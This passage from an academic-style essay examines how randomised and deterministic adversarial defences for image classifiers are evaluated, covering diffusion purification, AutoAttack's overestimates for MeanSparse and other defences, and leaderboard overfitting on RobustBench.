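Variants that squeezed images more were more robust with fixed noise. Yuezhang and Wei used the amount of squeezing to predict robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for three variants, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The prediction requires no gradients through the diffusion model, so leaderboard maintainers could use it to check the score of a defence's deterministic counterpart, and a score of 67% for a fixed-noise version of DiffPure would have looked suspicious.

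### How much of the remainder is real protection

The rest depends on both the attack and the defence. The next table combines both groups' results for purification with random denoising. The groups tested similar models, but separately.

| Study | Attack without knowledge of the draws | Accuracy | Accuracy with draws known | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuezhang and Wei | 40 steps, no averaging | 71.9% | 23.7% | 48.2 points |
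| Yuezhang and Wei | 40 steps, 15 draws | 59.3% | 23.7% | 35.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, no averaging | 60.25% | 16.80% | 43.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 draws | 47.27% | 16.80% | 30.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps, 20 draws | 41.02% | 16.80% | 24.2 points |

For Liu and colleagues' model, averaging and extra steps removed almost half of the remainder. Yuezhang and Wei's attack was probably weaker, since each step changed a colour value by only 0.27/255, compared with 2/255 for Liu and colleagues. Yuezhang and Wei's claim that EOT can't remove the remainder is therefore too strong if it means that all 48.2 points will remain. They acknowledge that they have no data for correlations between 0.2 and 1, and that EOT with many more draws might do better.

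But even a perfect attacker may be unable to remove all of it. For one image, let $f_r(x)$ be the model's answer when its random numbers are $r$, and let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that an actual attack finds. Three probabilities are worth separating:

$$K=\Pr_r\big[f_r(x+\delta)=y\text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\big],$$

$$B=\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\Pr_r\big[f_r(x+\delta)=y\big],\qquad M=\Pr_r\big[f_r(x+\hat\delta)=y\big].$$

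$K$ is the probability that the model survives an attacker who sees the random draw before choosing a perturbation. $B$ is the probability that it answers correctly against the best attacker who chooses without seeing the draw. $M$ is the accuracy an evaluator measures under a real attack of that second kind. It is always true that $K\le B\le M$. $B$ can't be lower than $K$ because a draw that resists every perturbation also resists the best one, and $M$ can't be lower than $B$ because a real attack may miss the best perturbation but can't beat it.

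The remainder is $M-K$, which splits into

$$M-K=(M-B)+(B-K).$$

$M-B$ comes from the weakness of the attack, and a better attack can remove it. $B-K$ is real protection for as long as the draws stay secret. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's example, a coin toss chooses between two classifiers. An attacker who knows the toss always succeeds, so $K=0$. The best attacker who doesn't know it succeeds half the time, so $B=50\%$. An attack using the averaged gradient fooled neither classifier, so $M=100\%$. Of the 100 points between $M$ and $K$, 50 were therefore real protection and 50 were due to the weak attack.

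For diffusion purification, nobody knows $B$. It can't be higher than the 41.02% that Liu and colleagues measured with their strongest attack. Several results suggest that it is well above 16.80%, but each has a weakness:

- **More draws stop helping.** Liu and colleagues found that using more draws per step brought the attack closer to the one that knows the draws, but that both this similarity and the accuracy then levelled off. Averaging may have reached its limit, although an attack with a different objective could still do better.
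- **The attack struggles even with a limited set of draws.** They also restricted the defence to 128 known sets of random numbers and averaged the attack's direction over all of them. This raised the loss much less than an attack on a single known set. They conclude that no direction works against every draw, but they tested only a single gradient step and measured the loss, not accuracy.
- **Majority voting doesn't help the attacker much.** Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure kept some robustness when it voted over several purifications. They attribute this to randomness, which dilutes large changes to individual pixels so that they have little effect on most runs.

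Other evidence suggests that attacks could still be improved. If Wang and colleagues are right that averaging over all draws misdirects the attack, a more selective attack could do better. An attack by Kassis and colleagues, which changes neighbouring pixels together in broad, smooth patterns, reduced the accuracy of purification defences to around 0%, even when the defences used majority voting. The attacker didn't know the draws, so some perturbations clearly work across nearly all of them. However, these perturbations aren't bound by the usual limit on how much each colour value can change, so we can't infer $B$ at a budget of 8/255 from this result.

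Yuezhang and Wei misleadingly describe the whole remainder as gradient masking. Gradient masking hides adversarial examples that the attacker could otherwise use. If a perturbation works for only one random draw in a hundred and the attacker can't predict the draw, the attacker has no reliable adversarial example to find.

In a deployed system, the protection depends on how the operator generates the random numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could predict the draws after learning the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. Researchers often fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment. If that line of code remains in the deployed system, the noise may follow the same sequence after every restart. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed would avoid this problem, but an attacker could still resubmit an image until a draw makes the model misclassify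 it.

### Robustness against invariance

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found another limit on what randomness can achieve. They studied defences that randomly transform an image before classification, and found that these protect a model less as it becomes more invariant to the transformation, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever random version of the image it receives.

Developers usually want invariance, though. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs will often misclassify ones that a defence has resized or covered in noise, which lowers its clean accuracy. Developers can fix this by training it on transformed images until the transformations no longer change its answers. But if every draw gives the same answer, a perturbation that fools the model on one draw fools it on all of them, so $B$ equals $K$ in the notation above and the randomness provides no protection.

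Diffusion purification adds noise, which makes the model's behaviour vary, and then removes it, which makes the behaviour more consistent. According to Liu and colleagues, Gao's group argued that removing the noise undermines the robustness gained by adding it. Liu and colleagues object that this explanation lacks strong experimental support.

More noise tends to increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. When Li, Sun and colleagues raised the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 in their faster version of DiffPure, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. When Liu and colleagues added another random stage to DiffPure's denoising, robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77% and clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Neither result isolates Gao's trade-off, because noise also destroys detail the classifier needs.

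Purification may partly escape the trade-off. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, it classified about 86% of clean images correctly with a single random draw, so its answers were fairly consistent. Yet an attack designed for one draw usually failed on another. Apparently, a model can give consistent answers to clean images even though the attacks that fool it change from draw to draw.

### A better deterministic counterpart

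The single-draw counterpart lacks both the unpredictability of the randomised defence and its variety of noise patterns. A deterministic model can keep that variety by averaging its results over many fixed patterns. Lucas and colleagues did this in their smoothing experiment, and the fixed version kept its robustness.

DiffPure might do the same. Averaging 50 random draws makes its answers much more predictable, but in the *MEFA* evaluation this lowered its accuracy under attack by only about 3 points. If a version with 50 fixed patterns scored almost as well, most of the protection would come from variety, and a rule against randomness would exclude very little. But an attacker could tailor the perturbation to those 50 patterns, so the score might be much lower.

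None of these studies measured the robust accuracy of such a counterpart for diffusion purification. Liu and colleagues came closest with a test that used 128 known sets of random numbers. Their result is encouraging, but the test used only one gradient step. A full test would need no new method, because the evaluator could compute the exact average gradient over the 50 patterns at every step.

With DiffPure's usual 100 denoising steps, each answer would take 5,000 runs of the diffusion model, although the five-step version would need only 250. RobustBench's maintainers would also have to decide whether repeated denoising breaks their separate rule against optimisation loops.

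## Whether entry rules prevent leaderboard overfitting

A developer who fixes a defence's random numbers can enter it in RobustBench, but can still overfit the leaderboard by raising the defence's rank without making it more robust. This can happen in at least three ways. In attack overfitting, developers adjust a defence until the standard attack fails, although a different attack would succeed. In test-set overfitting, they try many ideas on the same images and keep whatever happens to score well on them. In selective reporting, they test many versions and publish only the best score, which is partly due to luck.

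A ban on randomness mainly affects attack overfitting, because adding noise is an easy way to make an attack fail. It does nothing about test-set overfitting, since a deterministic model can fit the test images just as well as a randomised one. It helps a little against selective reporting, because a randomised model's score varies between runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports a randomised model's accuracy under AutoAttack as 61.8% on 100 images, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over ten runs. A developer who published only the best of ten such runs could expect to report about 65%. Selective reporting would be harder on RobustBench, where the maintainers run the test themselves.

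### Deterministic defences that misled AutoAttack

The k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only its largest activations, satisfies all three of RobustBench's restrictions, so the entry rules did nothing to correct its overstated robustness. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack, and 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. AutoAttack therefore removed about three quarters of the known overestimate.

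The developers probably didn't tune this defence against AutoAttack, because their paper appeared at a conference a few months before the AutoAttack paper did, both in 2020. The defence's design makes gradients misleading, so it can beat an attack without being tuned against it.

MeanSparse, from 2024, is a clearer case of overfitting to the leaderboard's attack. It adds an operation to networks that were already at or near the top of the leaderboard. The operation removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values, which hardly affects ordinary predictions but is meant to remove much of an adversarial perturbation's effect. MeanSparse set new records under AutoAttack, but the gains disappeared when a later evaluation added BPDA to AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks to replace the operation's unhelpful gradient with an approximation.

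The table shows three MeanSparse models and the differential-equation model mentioned earlier, which also adds to an existing network. The figures come from the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Addition | Data set | Network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
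| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every model scored 1.0 to 4.7 points higher than the network without the addition when tested with AutoAttack, but lower under the best known attack. The smallest loss, 0.4 points, could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. MALT, a newer attack, lowered the top CIFAR-100 entry's score by only 0.01 points and another entry's by 0.06. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, other evaluations have lowered the scores of only four by more than half a point: two MeanSparse models, the differential-equation model and k-winners-take-all. This is evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, although people may not have tried hard to break some of the other 94.

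It would be hard to write an entry rule that excluded every model whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. MeanSparse changes the activations, the differential-equation model solves an equation inside the network, and the denoiser that Boytsov and colleagues built is an ordinary differentiable network. A second evaluation revealed the overestimate for MeanSparse, and the leaderboard records the result in its column for the best known accuracy. It now ranks the strongest MeanSparse model second, behind the network that MeanSparse was supposed to improve. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described this model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, using the old figure of 75.28%.

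A high rank under AutoAttack may also not carry over to other attackers. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested leading models against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. The model that AutoAttack fooled least often, on 25.48% of images, did worse against these attacks than the other top models. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and black-box attackers often design their images on ordinary networks. Its lead of about half a point over the next model under AutoAttack is a poor guide to which of the two better resists black-box attacks, although its AutoAttack score isn't wrong.

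### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a randomised defence that seemed to rival the best models on RobustBench without adversarial training. It works in three steps:

1. It makes four copies of the image at different resolutions, scales them to the same size, and adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour to each.
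2. A network processes all four copies together. Small classifiers attached to its internal layers each produce their own class scores.
3. A procedure called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class, it then uses the third-highest remaining score, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the answer.

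The idea behind the last two steps is that an attack on the network's final answer leaves most of the earlier layers' answers intact.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. They compared their results with RobustBench's leaderboards, where these scores would have ranked third for CIFAR-10 and first for CIFAR-100. With some adversarial training, the scores rose to 78.13% and 51.28%.

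But the CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images. The 71.88% figure has a standard error of 4 points, so it can't support a claim to third place among models tested on 10,000 images. The 78.13% figure is 4.4 points above the leaderboard's best model, only slightly more than the figure's standard error.

The final test was also not fully independent of the defence's development. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the version for randomised models only at the end, to avoid tuning the defence against it. But that version consists of almost the same two attacks as the first two in the standard version, which they had used during development, including when they compared learning rates on 128 test images. They describe their search for good settings as minimal, so this probably explains little of the high score, but a standard attack is a weaker test of a defence developed against it.

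Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images at a budget of 8/255. The larger and adversarially trained versions were not public, so they couldn't test the 78.13% model. Each row from the fourth to the sixth adds to the attack in the row above:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
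| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used existing techniques to show that AutoAttack had overstated the defence's robustness by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

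The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from replacing CrossMax, which uses no random numbers, with a simple average while designing the attack. Averaging over random draws initially removed 5 points, and a later step that removed 16 also included more draws. A developer could have frozen the noise and submitted a deterministic version that still contained CrossMax, and AutoAttack might well have overrated its robustness too.

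The ban on randomness kept this defence off RobustBench, where it would have ranked far too high. But the paper still compared the defence with the leaderboard, and readers saw the inflated score anyway.

An existing check would have revealed the problem. The evaluator replaces the defence's final layer and retrains it so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget. An adequate attack should then succeed on every image. The original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time. Leaderboard maintainers could run the same check on new entries, randomised or not, to learn whether their standard attack works on each model.

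Adaptive attacks need checking as well. Fort found that a programming error in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation had produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. The corrected evaluation saves the adversarial images and scores them with a separate program. This is a sensible requirement for anyone who asks for a rival's leaderboard score to be lowered.

### Repeated use of one test set

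Even a perfect attack would not prevent test-set overfitting. Suppose a contest has 10,000 test images in two classes and shows every submission's exact score. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, then reverses every answer in the lists that score below 50%. Each list now matches the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote over all 1,000 lists scores about 60% on the test images, but it would still score only about 50% on new ones.

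Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals much less. It shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If $R_{t-1}$ is the error rate currently on display, $R_S(f_t)$ is the new submission's error rate on the test set and $\eta$ is the margin, the leaderboard displays

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

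where the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The next table uses invented submissions and a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Actual error rate | Needed for a new score | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | anything | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 29.1% | below 29% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.7% | below 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 28.3% | below 28% | 29% |

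The participant never learns that submissions 2 and 3 were slightly better than the first, and so can't build on what may have been luck. The trick with random guesses fails for the same reason. Lists of random guesses usually score within half a point of 50%, so the displayed score would hardly ever change after the first list.

The method works because an error rate can fall by a whole percentage point at most about 100 times, so the display can reveal only a limited amount about the hidden labels, however many submissions someone makes. Blum and Hardt prove that with $k$ submissions and $n$ test images, the displayed best score is wrong by at most the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten but increases the Ladder's bound by only 26%.

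A participant with several accounts can get around some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It also grows with the inverse cube of the error the organisers will tolerate, so halving that error takes about eight times as many examples.

These are worst cases, and ordinary competitors may do much less damage. Little overfitting had occurred in one contest on the competition platform Kaggle, and when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to its real submissions, the ranking did not differ significantly from the original.

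RobustBench couldn't adopt the Ladder without changes, because CIFAR-10's test labels are public, whereas Kaggle withholds its test labels. Croce and colleagues also supply software that loads the test images and attacks a model in a few lines of code, so developers can test as many versions as they like privately and submit only the best. The maintainers would first need a secret set of images. Since they already run the evaluations, they could then attack each submitted model on those images and publish only clear improvements. If the required margin were one point, the top two CIFAR-10 models would tie.

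Blum and Hardt give a standard formula for the sampling error of models that developers chose without looking at the test set. For 98 models and 10,000 images, the formula guarantees only that every score is within 2.0 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. Comparing two models on the same images is usually more precise, but many neighbouring entries on RobustBench are only a few hundredths of a point apart.

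### Testing on new images

Testing models on new images is a direct way to check for test-set overfitting, because a model that has merely fitted the old images should lose its advantage on the new ones. Croce and colleagues tested models from the Model Zoo on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so the progress up to 2021 was not just an effect of reusing one test set.

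A correlation across many models doesn't show that two entries half a point apart would keep their order. The result is also several years old, and developers have used the same 10,000 images since.

This check also could not have detected attack overfitting, because Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack on both sets. A defence that hides its gradients on the original images also hides them on new ones. MeanSparse might have kept its apparent lead on CIFAR-10.1, just as it did on CIFAR-10 until somebody changed the attack. A leaderboard therefore needs both new images and new attacks, and an entry rule doesn't provide either.

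### Whether the rules narrow research

Strict entry rules might also steer researchers towards whatever the leaderboard can measure. In 2021, Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries on their leaderboard were all variants of adversarial training, with improvements such as extra data and averaged weights.

This is still true of the current leaderboard. Of the top eight models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, four are adversarially trained networks and the other four add something to such a network or mix it with an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* treats all 186 entries in its four tracks as adversarially trained, which is slightly too broad because the CIFAR-10 list includes a network trained for provable robustness. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in *VanillaBench* date from 2024, so the leaderboard shows little of what researchers have tried since.

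The lack of variety matters more because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* compared each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average, and the gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. A different approach that avoided this loss would be valuable even if it were somewhat less robust.

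But the entry rules probably aren't the main reason adversarial training dominates. RobustBench accepts other deterministic defences, and they have mostly done badly. Four CIFAR-10 entries that propose other training methods, such as clustering images or restricting the network's internal features, have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Zhang and colleagues say that, apart from adversarial training, all defences supported only by experiments have eventually been broken.

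*Keep It Real* describes a possible exception. It tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification, some of which fill in realistic detail lost in compression. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, one model that does this kept 34.5% accuracy under adaptive attacks, compared with 16.3% for a version that produced less realistic images. The average for RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models is 46.7%. The attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, so the 34.5% may be too high. Still, the compression model is deterministic and has usable gradients, so RobustBench's rules would not obviously exclude it.

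Researchers have also kept developing defences that the rules exclude, as the many purification papers since 2022 show. The standard attack may influence these researchers more than the entry rules do. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) seeks robustness through a different way of training and still presents AutoAttack as the standard tool. Developers who can't enter RobustBench can still tune their defences to AutoAttack, the attack it uses.

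Another worry is that similar defences may share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by designing adversarial images using only one defence, then trying them on others of the same type. They used ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 4/255. Among four adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, the images fooled the other models only 5.8% of the time on average. Even an attacker with full access fooled these models on just 14% to 42% of images, so the low transfer rate partly reflects their robustness. About 18% of the direct attack's success carried over to the other models.

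Among purification defences, the average was 80.4%. The eight targets included simple filters and JPEG compression as well as randomised defences such as DiffPure. Every purifier in the test fed the same undefended classifier, while the adversarially trained classifiers all differed, so the result doesn't prove that purifiers are more alike than adversarially trained networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier alone isn't enough for images to transfer well, since images designed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

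This result weakens the argument that admitting randomised defences automatically makes the leaderboard more diverse. As in the coin-toss example, picking a purifier at random for each image helps only if no single perturbation fools all the purifiers, and here one perturbation often did. Maintainers who want variety could reward it directly by reporting how often adversarial images designed against existing entries also fool a new one.
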